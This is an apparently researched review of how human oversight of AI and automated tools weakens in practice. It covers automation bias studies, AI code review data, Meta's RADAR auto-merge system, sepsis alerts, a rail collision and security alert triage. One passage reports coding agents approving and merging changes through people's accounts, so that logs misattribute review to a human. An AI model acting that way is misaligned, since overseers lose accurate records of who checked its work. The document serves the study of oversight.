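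Participants readily spotted faulty code when an automated check failed, but they often missed defects that passed the checks and remained highly confident in their judgment. Many ran generic checks of their own that could not have exposed the particular fault, and some produced evidence of the fault and misread it. A log of who opened the file and ran the program would have recorded plenty of human oversight, even though in this setting the automated checks effectively determined when people looked hard.

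Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without evaluating it. Several said they deliberately checked less when a task was unimportant or time was short, and one called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Another, who had examined the system's work closely at first, said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This is the feedback loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model. But one user said that when she was busy she "might not even realize" she was accepting work unchecked, and several noticed only when something went wrong. One of them said an AI had cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it".

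Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common each pattern is, but they suggest that the same person may, in the same week, sometimes choose to rely on a tool and sometimes rely on it without deciding to. An organization of such people could come to depend on the tool through a mixture of small, sensible choices and lapses that no one noticed.

People who oversee an agent also need to understand what it produces. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help gets in the way of that understanding. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to build two features with Trio, a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, which ran the trial, engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and engineers without it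 67%. The group with the assistant finished the coding about two minutes faster, but that difference was not statistically significant. The gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging questions, where engineers had to work out why code was failing, which is roughly the skill a reviewer needs.

How the engineers used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Four who had it write everything averaged 39%. Four who repeatedly asked it to debug or verify their code had the lowest average, 24%, and their approach was the closest in the trial to relying on an AI checker. These groups are tiny. The engineers also chose their own approach, so the weaker ones may have relied on the assistant more because they needed more help.

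The engineers were learning something new and took the quiz minutes after the task, so the trial can't show whether experienced reviewers lose skills they already have. It is more relevant to the junior engineers who will replace them.

### Attempts to keep people checking

Adding a second person is an obvious remedy, but it made no significant difference when Skitka compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs, using the same kind of aid. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped watch the instruments and worked through multiplication problems. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events the aid failed to announce. If two people had watched independently, each missing events at that rate, a pair would have missed only about 0.6 events. An improvement that large should have been visible with 48 crews of each kind. Sagan's social shirking would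 produce such a result, although the multiplication must also have distracted the partners.

The same experiment compared types of training. Students given the standard training, which taught them that they could verify the aid's instructions, followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those taught that they must verify followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Another group also heard an explanation of automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them, and followed 2.59. That is a third fewer than with the standard training and one of the larger benefits in this literature, but these students still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to every message from the aid had no effect.

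None of the training reduced omission errors, which are the greater concern when reliance is informal. Reviewers who have been warned about bad advice can check each piece of advice as it arrives, but when the tool makes no comment, nothing prompts them to remember the training.

Organizations often respond to doubts about AI by declaring that a named person remains accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested a version of this in the 1990s with pilots who flew aircraft with computerized cockpits. Holding pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only by looking back through the data, and careful pilots may be more likely both to check and to feel responsible. Naming an accountable person in a handbook is more like the accountability the experimenters imposed than the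 accountability some pilots felt.

Another approach is to make people stop and think before they act on a tool's output, which researchers call cognitive forcing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a classifier that warns people when a chatbot uses manipulative tactics on them. In an experiment with 150 people in the United States, the classifier ran in the background for everyone, so the experiment tested the effect of showing people its results. Those who only received warnings made an average of 5.33 errors, and those who also had to reflect made 4.90. The difference is small compared with the variation among participants, and neither kind of warning led to significantly fewer errors overall.

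*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, even though seeing a tool's reasoning would seem to help a reviewer check it. Anthropic hides its coding agent's explanations from the auto mode classifier for a similar reason.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they submit their own. Reviewers would then search the code without being steered by the AI, which could still add what they missed. This seems promising, and it would also keep a running record of what people catch without help. But Tufano and colleagues did not test the approach, it saves no time, and a busy team would feel constant pressure to skip the unaided review.

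Researchers needed known errors in all of these experiments to measure what people missed, but none of the experiments tested regularly planting errors as a remedy. The nearest evidence comes from the 1993 flight simulator experiment, where people kept catching failures when the routine's reliability kept changing. Copying that would mean making the tool worse on purpose, which Bainbridge warned against, and we don't yet know whether planted faults would keep reviewers alert between tests. The interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* raise the same doubt, because a visible failure clearly brought people's attention back, but nobody knows how long it stayed.

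Another kind of remedy accepts that people will read less and tries to choose where they do so. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which people judged claims with the help of an AI's predictions. Participants gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. Because the same people can underuse an AI's advice and still check less because of it, a general instruction to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, is unlikely to work well.

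The best arrangement that Agarwal and colleagues found was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with its full prediction. An organization that adopted this would give up human checks on many cases, but it would do so openly and after measuring the result. People would spend their remaining effort on the cases where they help. The weak point is that no one would see the AI's confident mistakes, so someone would have to keep sampling the automated cases, and sample them again when the model or the type of work changed.

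### An hour with a tool

Skitka's students spent a little over an hour with their aid, and Tufano's developers spent about as long on each review. That is too short for the gradual pressure Rasmussen describes or the loss of skill Bainbridge describes to appear. The participants also saw far more errors than most people do at work. The aid in the simulator was wrong on 12% of events, and every program in the code review experiment contained at least one planted problem. Going by Wolfe's result, reviewers who see a serious bug every few weeks should miss a larger share of them. But an engineer whose name is on a release has more reason to be careful than a student earning course credit, so the laboratory figures could be too high or too low for real workplaces.

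These experiments show that people can start checking less within half an hour, with no manager involved. They can't show what an organization does next, because no participant could change staffing or deadlines. Measuring dependence would require letting people get used to an oversight tool for months and then taking it away, and none of the researchers did this. Shen and Tamkin did test people without AI, but on something they had only just learned.

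*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a similar gap in research on learning. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what those people could do alone, while controlled studies measure that directly but in small groups. Fan argues that current measurements can't settle whether AI has eroded skills across the population. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to independent tests of their ability, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or evaluations. For code review, a company could randomly assign whole teams to see the AI's comments before or after writing their own, and test everyone on planted faults, with the tool switched off, at the beginning and end of a year.

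## Code review bots: evidence from software repositories

Human code reviewers look for bugs, but they also have to understand code that someone else wrote, which spreads knowledge around a team. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calls review "fundamentally a comprehension activity". If an AI took over review, a team could be left with nobody who understands its product, even if the AI found every bug. Review also assigns responsibility, because a named colleague has agreed to the change. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for handing most review to AI agents, would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code for which a named person must answer.

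Before language models could review code, bots did so using fixed rules, for instance to scan for known security flaws. *Quality Gatekeepers* (Wessel et al., 2021) analyzed 1,194 open-source projects around the time each adopted such a bot. Afterward, projects merged more pull requests (proposed code changes) each month, and maintainers, the people who decide what to merge, communicated less with contributors. Some projects also rejected fewer changes. Wessel and colleagues interviewed 12 maintainers and contributors and heard that the bots made maintainers more confident about merging, though merge counts don't show whether that confidence was justified.

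### How people review code written by AI

Coding agents now open pull requests themselves. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests opened by agents in fairly popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% received no review comments, and another 23% received comments only from AI agents. A person commented on the remaining 16%, so at least 84% received no evaluative comment from a human.

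Many of the human comments weren't evaluations either. About 28% gave an agent instructions, such as to fix a failing test, and 7% dealt with other automation. The remaining 65% included remarks like "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), which Duma and colleagues could not reliably separate from substantive criticism.

Despite these figures, people commented on AI-written changes about as often as on human-written ones (30.1% and 30.8%) in projects where both agents and people submitted changes. Visible human review was limited for both. People's role in the review differed more. Among changes that received any review, only people reviewed 25% of the human-written ones, compared with 8% of the AI-written ones. About 26% of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

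A maintainer can also read a change closely, find nothing wrong and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues count this as no review, even if the maintainer clicked "approve", because their data can't distinguish it from merging the change unread. A developer may also have corrected the agent's work in a chat window before the pull request existed.

That second possibility may explain a difference between two coding agents in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which examined 364 merged agent pull requests by hand. It found neither a round of feedback nor an edit by a reviewer in 79% of them. One or the other appeared in 29 of 49 pull requests by GitHub's Copilot, but in only 1 of 167 by OpenAI's Codex. People probably used the two agents differently, since Codex's code is unlikely to have been so much better that it hardly ever needed correcting.

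Records can also overstate human review. *Who Approved This?* (2026) searched transcripts of coding agents at a financial technology startup and found agents issuing approval and merge commands through people's accounts. The log then lists a person as the approver, whether she read the change and told the agent to approve it or never opened it.

Records can also make a person's decision look like a bot's. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) identified 54 merged pull requests, 0.24% of the total, whose records listed an automated approver. In 33 of them, a person had already finished reviewing and the bot only carried out the merge. The other 21 had no recorded review, but someone may have set up a rule to merge changes once the tests passed. An auditor looking for an approval point needs to know who decided to merge, but the log may show only which account carried out the merge.

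### When only a bot comments

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-written changes that only AI reviewers had commented on with changes that only people had commented on. The comparison covered only changes without a formal approval or rejection, because no AI reviewer in the data had given one on its own. Projects merged 45% of the 281 changes with only AI comments and closed 35% without merging. They merged 68% of the 1,176 changes with only human comments and closed 22% without merging. The rest stayed open.

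Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should support people rather than replace them. That may be good advice, but the higher failure rate of changes with only AI comments is weak evidence for it. Maintainers are more likely to comment on changes they want, while a bot comments on any change submitted. An unwanted change would therefore tend to receive only AI comments and then fail, however good those comments were.

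The researchers also blame noisy feedback. In 60% of the 98 changes that projects closed without merging after comments only from AI, at most about 30% of the comments raised an important problem, according to a keyword-based classification. But the researchers didn't run the same analysis on merged changes, so they can't show that noise was the reason these weren't merged. The 127 changes that projects did merge after comments only from AI may matter more to the question of reliance, and nobody knows how many of them a person read.

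*On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,416 bot comments on 4,532 agent-written changes. When bots left more comments on a change, the comments were less relevant on average and the change took longer to merge. Both correlations were weak (about 0.2, where 1 is perfect), and complicated changes might attract more comments and take longer anyway. Comment quality had almost no relation to how the change fared. Duma, Chowdhury and Fatima's groups all used AIDev, a public collection of agent pull requests assembled in 2025, so their results are not independent.

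Programmers often ignored comments from earlier AI reviewers. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 22,000 comments by 16 tools in 178 established projects. For a subset, the team used language models to judge whether later edits addressed each comment. Programmers acted on 60% of human comments but on only 0.9% to 19.2% of AI comments, depending on the tool. The most used tool often gave no specific suggestion. Programmers acted more often on comments that were short, included code or came from a tool that a developer had triggered deliberately. These tools mostly ran on models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, so today's reviewers probably do better.

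People who ignore more than four in five of a tool's comments are hardly deferring to its advice. But they may still make omission errors if they feel that a change has already been reviewed and needs less of their attention. Even the developers in Tufano's experiment, who took the comments seriously, searched less widely because of them.

Sun and colleagues found that 66 of the 178 projects had an AI reviewer in their configuration files but no comments from it. An auditor who checked only the configuration would count those projects as having AI review, despite no evidence that the reviewer had run.

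### Whether people review less after a tool arrives

In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) followed 689 maintainers who began using Copilot's reviewer after GitHub released it in early 2025, and compared the change in their activity with the change among maintainers who hadn't adopted it. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and left about 14% more comments on each.

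Xu and colleagues suggest that a fast, always available reviewer encouraged people to submit more changes. Human submissions jumped in the first month and later fell below those in the comparison group, while submissions from automated accounts, mostly simple rule-based bots, kept rising. Projects merged human changes slightly faster, and bot changes more slowly, when Copilot had reviewed them.

This is evidence against the idea that an AI reviewer automatically makes people stop working, but it has two weaknesses. Maintainers chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have done so because their projects were getting busier. The comment count may also include Copilot's own comments, in which case it would rise after adoption even if people wrote no more than before.

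*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Over the period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, and silent approvals stayed at about 50%.

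People left written comments on more pull requests than before, but the share with such comments fell because the volume of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. Based on the shares above, for every 100 pull requests at the start and the 310 or so that later replaced them, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

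The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. So people kept up their close reviewing and clicked "approve" on much of the rest. This fits the oversight saturation that Reid and colleagues describe better than it fits complacency. Reviewers weren't noticeably easier on AI code, either. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and were no less likely to get a human review.

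The company later reverted a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and follow-up fixes didn't rise. These results are reassuring about sudden disasters, but they are weak evidence about bugs that take months to surface. They also don't show whether the AI reviewers made up for the missing human review or whether much of that review had never caught anything.

The company openly decided to double its output. He et al. describe no comparable decision to reduce human review, although late in the period the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Its main measure, merged pull requests, couldn't show that human review was shrinking. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and track the code that people no longer read.

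### Fewer comments per line

Bodkin and colleagues looked for a similar trend across 224 organizations that publish AI software. Their paper mainly proposes audits of whether developers understand their own code, and it uses review comments as a rough sign of attention. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026, and excluded 42 accounts that submit very large numbers of changes.

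By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 rate for changes with no detectable AI involvement, and to 36% for changes with detectable involvement. These rates cover only changes that a person had formally reviewed. The fall was nearly as large in the 332 projects that were active throughout, so newly added projects can't explain most of it.

Part of the decline comes from larger changes. The monthly totals that Bodkin and colleagues publish allow a calculation of how many comments each reviewed change received:

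| Period and type of change | Average lines per reviewed change | Human comments per change | Human comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 366 | 1.45 | 3.96 |
| June 2026, no AI detected | 603 | 1.10 | 1.82 |
| June 2026, AI detected | 772 | 1.11 | 1.44 |

Comments per line fell partly because reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments per change and partly because changes grew larger. In June 2026, reviewers wrote as many comments on changes with detected AI use as on those without, but the AI-assisted changes had more lines.

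A reviewer who faces 65% more code and writes a quarter fewer comments may well be reading less carefully. But the line counts include automatically generated files, which few people read. An AI reviewer may also have caught the obvious problems first, leaving a person less to comment on. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive of reduced attention", which seems about right.

The share of changes that got any human review barely moved. For changes without detected AI use, it was about 77% in early 2024 and 79% in June 2026. For AI-assisted changes, it was usually lower, by a median of 8 percentage points. That gap disappears when each project is weighted by its number of regular contributors instead of every change being counted equally, with both kinds of change at 78% in June 2026. The lower overall rate seems to come from projects that merge many AI-assisted changes relative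 to their number of regular contributors.

The division between the two kinds of change is imprecise. Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end, but many tools leave no mark, so the other group must include a good deal of AI-written code.

People reviewed about half of the merged changes from high-volume accounts in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Over roughly the same period, these accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 5% to 15%. But among projects that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026, which means much of the drop came from projects that joined the sample or became active later. The researchers define these accounts by volume alone and don't know how many of them use AI.

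### RADAR, a system that merges without human review

Meta had the same problem of too much code. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that within a year the average change that a person merged doubled in length, and developers submitted 51% more changes each. They attribute most of the growth to AI agents. Reviewers got to a shrinking share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands waiting. Meta explicitly decided to merge some changes with no human review, and built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) to do it.

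RADAR first sorts changes by author and source. Some come from scripts that make the same mechanical edit across the code. People at Meta approve each script once, and its changes then skip individual review. Others come from AI models, including an agent that follows "runbooks", prewritten prompts for a particular job such as deleting unused code. Human programmers write the rest.

Each source has its own eligibility rules. A runbook qualifies only if, over the past 60 days, its changes have caused no failures in live products and people have rarely reverted or rejected them. Each runbook also has a daily limit, which can reach 2,000 changes for those with good records. Human authors must have a suitable role and belong to a team that is on call for problems. RADAR excludes open-source code and code subject to US financial reporting rules.

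Next, a machine learning model scores how likely the change is to cause trouble. Meta sets the cutoff by percentile, so the 20th percentile admits only the safest 20% of changes. The usual cutoff is the 5th percentile for human-written changes and the 20th for changes from most AI sources, while trusted runbooks get the 50th.

A language model then reads the code. The change passes this step only if the model classifies every edit as a safe type, such as added tests or better documentation, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If the model finds any sign of a bug, a security hole or a major restructuring, the change goes to a person. The change must also pass automatic checks, including the project's tests.

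RADAR merges an approved AI-written change after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author whose change passes can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterward. If the change also meets stricter criteria, RADAR waives the later review.

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Meta had moved a risk cutoff from the 25th to the 50th percentile, and RADAR was approving 60% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues don't give the earlier approval rate, so the move's effect on approvals is unclear. RADAR-reviewed changes had one-third the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

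Those ratios don't show that RADAR reviews better than people do, because Meta selected the changes for being low-risk. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. An unflagged change would then be about 14 times less likely to cause an incident than a flagged one, whoever reviewed it. RADAR also applies several other filters. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this confounding.

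The ratios are also based on all reviewed changes, including about 200,000 that RADAR didn't merge. If every incident came from the changes it did merge, the incident rate for those would be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes. That is still very low, and it supports the narrower conclusion that the whole system of filters picks out changes that seldom cause incidents. To find out what human review would have added, Meta could send a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers and count the bugs they find.

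According to the paper, RADAR also cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% cut would bring the time to zero. If the figure means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer than RADAR's, the reduction was about 77%. If it means that they took 3.3 times as long, the reduction was about 70%. The median time changes spent in review fell by 35%.

### A recorded decision and an unrecorded trend

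RADAR removes human review far more completely than anything in the open-source data, but Meta knows which changes skip human review and why. Someone set each cutoff and can tighten it, and Meta can block a single runbook after an incident without stopping the rest. Parts of Meta can also choose different levels of risk, and one has loosened the risk-score cutoff for automated changes so far that it effectively relies on the AI reviewer instead.

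In the open-source projects, comments per line fell by half or more, and the studies identify no decision that caused the drop. Some maintainers may have agreed on lighter review in a meeting or chat that the studies didn't cover. Where there was no such agreement, there is no cutoff to tighten, and a maintainer who wanted to restore the old level of scrutiny would first have to notice the drop.

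An organization can still drift from a decision it has recorded, as NASA did in Vaughan's account of the space shuttle, and Adams and colleagues recommend gradually relaxing strict cutoffs as confidence grows. Meta has a better safeguard than NASA had if it keeps measuring incidents, but review also has purposes that incidents don't measure, such as sharing knowledge. Adams and colleagues say the loss of shared knowledge is acceptable so far because RADAR's changes differ from the ones people usually review. They cite a network analysis for this without giving its figures, and they warn that the tradeoff may change as RADAR covers more code.

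Meta probably couldn't switch RADAR off easily. RADAR reviews 25,000 changes on its busiest days, and at a 60% approval rate, human reviewers who were already behind would have to review about 15,000 more changes on each of those days.

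## Alert fatigue: evidence from hospitals, a railway and security teams

An AI code reviewer comments on changes that somebody may read anyway, but an alarm takes people away from other work. When real problems are rare, most alarms are false.

Suppose an alarm covers 1,000 cases, 10 of which are real problems. With a recall of 90%, it catches 9 of them. With a false-positive rate of 10%, it also flags 99 of the 990 harmless cases. Staff receive 108 alerts, of which about 1 in 12 is real. Perfect recall would add only one real alert, but cutting the false-positive rate to 2% would reduce the false alerts to about 20, so nearly one alert in three would be real.

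If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, all 108 take 18 hours, or two hours for each real problem found. People with other duties can rarely spare that much time. Someone who dismisses an alert unread will be right 11 times out of 12, so each dismissal seems reasonable, just as approving a coding agent's permission requests without reading them seems reasonable to a programmer. But a team that investigates a random quarter of its alerts will find only about two of the ten problems, which reduces recall from 90% for the alarm alone to little more than 20% for the alarm and team together.

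People can do much better than that if they recognize false alerts at a glance. Someone who judged every alert perfectly would also dismiss 11 in 12, or 92%. So a high dismissal rate, like a high approval rate in code review, doesn't show whether people are reading what they dismiss or approve.

### Drug alerts

When doctors order drugs by computer, the software warns them about allergies, risky combinations and unusual doses. Doctors override most of these warnings. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, reviewed 17 papers and found override rates of 49% to 96%. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found nearly the same range in 23 studies. At the hospital studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical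 Decision Support Systems* (2023), doctors overrode 92% of drug-interaction alerts, coincidentally the same share that a perfect reader would dismiss in the example.

Many of these overrides are sound. Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) examined more than 150,000 allergy warnings in one health system, where clinicians overrode about four in five. Independent reviewers judged more than 96% of the overrides appropriate, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. Even so, a 4% error rate across all those overrides would mean more than 4,500 mistakes.

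Results for other kinds of alert are less reassuring. In the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts considered between 0% and 95% of drug-interaction overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Reviewers within a study mostly agreed, so some of that spread probably comes from hospitals using different alerts and standards. One of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding was "will monitor", which suggests that some had read the warning and planned to watch the patient, though others may have picked the quickest answer on the list. All five studies that looked for harm reported more adverse drug events from inappropriate overrides.

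*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, by Jessica Ancker and colleagues, examined nearly 1.6 million reminders and drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City received. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. The study also followed six new reminders over time to test a common explanation for alert fatigue, that people become numb to a warning they keep seeing. Only the flu shot reminder showed an early peak and then a decline, probably because patients seen late in the season had already had their shots.

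If people are overloaded rather than numb, they might respond again once the number of alerts falls. But six reminders are weak evidence for that, and these clinicians were already receiving thousands of others a year. Much of the 30% drop could come from dilution. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit, so adding one that everybody ignores would lower the acceptance rate by 24% even if attention to the others stayed the same.

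Clinicians in the same data accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. After overriding an alert for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats. People who have stopped reading alerts may not feel tired of them. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, said "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved". A hospital that surveyed its staff about alert fatigue might mistake that answer for a sign that it had no problem with alerts.

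### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can kill quickly, so hospitals want early warning of it. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

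The model missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations. It caught 33% of the cases, not much better than the 18% it would have caught by flagging the same share of hospitalizations at random. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. An alert is most useful when staff haven't already acted, and the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

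Karandeep Singh, who worked on the test, explained part of the problem in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it. A tool that learns from people's decisions can learn to miss the same cases they do.

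Healthcare Innovation reported that Epic disputed the conclusions, objecting that the researchers had set a low threshold for alerts, which produces more false positives. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model would also have missed more than 67% of cases. Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. If the system caused that reduction, it saved lives even though many of its alerts were probably false. But *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), a later test in two emergency departments, found that the original model caught only 14.7% of cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

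In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It beat the original on every measure in all four. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the original.

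Staff may not notice as much improvement as those results suggest. When the researchers set the new model to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The lowest figure, from Michigan, was about the same as in the 2021 test, although the two tests defined sepsis differently. The new model probably catches many more cases there, but a nurse who responds to an alert is about as likely as before to find no sepsis. The model also keeps rescoring patients, so one patient can set off many alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, but there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

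Wong, Currey and colleagues also made a rare admission of dependence in reporting the 2026 test. They would have preferred to run both versions in shadow mode, but couldn't because the hospitals "were dependent on these models for clinical care". All four health systems, including Michigan, had used the original model for live alerts before they switched.

Nobody measured whether staff in these hospitals would now catch fewer cases without alerts than they did before the first version arrived. They might catch just as many, because the original version added little in the 2021 test. To find out, the hospitals would have to turn off the alerts for some patients, which they consider too risky.

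### The Washington Metro collision

Hospital staff sometimes deliberately disable alarms, according to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), which covers 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors. Thirty of the studies found mainly negative effects. On the Washington Metro, software dismissed alarms automatically.

On June 22, 2009, a Metro train hit a stopped train near Fort Totten station in Washington, D.C., killing nine people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), traced the collision to a faulty track circuit, the equipment that detects whether a train is on a section of track. The circuit had missed almost every train since a crew replaced a part five days earlier. Most trains coasted into the next section, where the system detected them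 again. The train that was hit had been moving slowly and stopped with its whole length inside the faulty section, so the system signaled the train behind it to accelerate to 55 miles per hour.

The control center's software raised an alarm when a circuit appeared occupied or vacant in a pattern that made no sense. It raised about 8,000 of these alarms a week across the network, or one every 76 seconds. The transit authority classed them as "minor" because there were so many. If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the software acknowledged and deleted it. For five days, alarms from the faulty circuit would have appeared on the controllers' screens and then vanished.

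The NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" the controllers, and that they could not have been expected to foresee the collision. It also said it was unclear what controllers were supposed to do about such an alarm. Drivers also had a warning, since almost all of them briefly lost their speed signal in the faulty section. But such losses were common, and the NTSB found no record that any driver reported one there.

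Someone at the authority classed the alarms as minor, probably because nearly all of them were a nuisance. That decision determined what stayed on a screen, but it also meant that a circuit could lose track of trains for days without anyone having to investigate. The authority could instead have repaired the roughly 100 circuits, out of 3,000, that caused most of the alarms. This would have made the control room much quieter without hiding any alarms.

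The authority also had a second tool for this problem. In 2005, two drivers braked by hand and stopped about 50 feet and 20 feet short of trains that another circuit had failed to detect. Engineers then wrote a program to search past records for trains that disappeared from a circuit too soon. They ran it weekly for about a year, then gave it to the maintenance department and recommended running it monthly. After the collision, managers told a superintendent that staff had been running it monthly or even weekly, but he could find no records of this. Even if staff had run it every month, there would have been about a one-in-six chance of a run falling within the five days before the collision. Engineers later began running it twice a day.

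The flood of alarms was only one of the problems. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the circuit failure and the authority's failure to make sure that technicians used the better circuit test it had introduced after the 2005 incidents. None of the technicians the investigators interviewed knew about that test.

### AI that reads alerts for security analysts

Many organizations employ analysts to review alerts from software that looks for intruders. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 analysts and interviewed 21. The analysts confirmed that their tools raise very many false alarms. But the interviews suggested that most of these were "benign triggers", in which the tool had correctly detected something unusual that had a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator scanning the company's own network. A more accurate detector would not remove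 those alerts, because recognizing them as harmless requires knowing what is normal in that organization. AI agents may add to them, since an agent can run thousands of commands at three in the morning as part of its ordinary work.

Analysts often can't put that knowledge into words. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security center real alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly separated real problems from false alarms 83% of the time but could rarely justify their decisions correctly. An AI trained on their records could therefore learn which alerts to close, but not the reasons for closing them.

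The volume of security alerts makes some automation hard to avoid. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), analysts at large centers process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and almost none are confirmed break-ins. Reviewing 20,000 alerts at five minutes each would take more than 200 people a full shift.

Security teams can use AI without letting it decide how to handle alerts. *REFINE* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues in which analysts mostly used language models to understand alerts and seldom to decide what to do about them. Other systems close alerts themselves. AACT, for example, imitates analysts' past actions to close harmless alerts and pass on critical ones. *CORTEX* (2025) lists it among systems with reduced workloads and few reported misses. Researchers are still working out how far to trust the newest kind, AI agents that investigate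 each alert by searching security records. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduces a benchmark for five agent designs and calls their use for the initial sorting of alerts "largely underexplored".

The example of 108 alerts shows why a filter is attractive. Suppose an AI closes 90% of the false alerts and passes on 8 of the 9 real ones, and that people now read every alert they receive and recognize every real problem.

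| Arrangement | Alerts people receive | Share that are real | Real problems people find |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, people read a random quarter | 108 | 8% | About 2 |
| Filter passes 8 of 9 real alerts | 18 | 44% | 8 |
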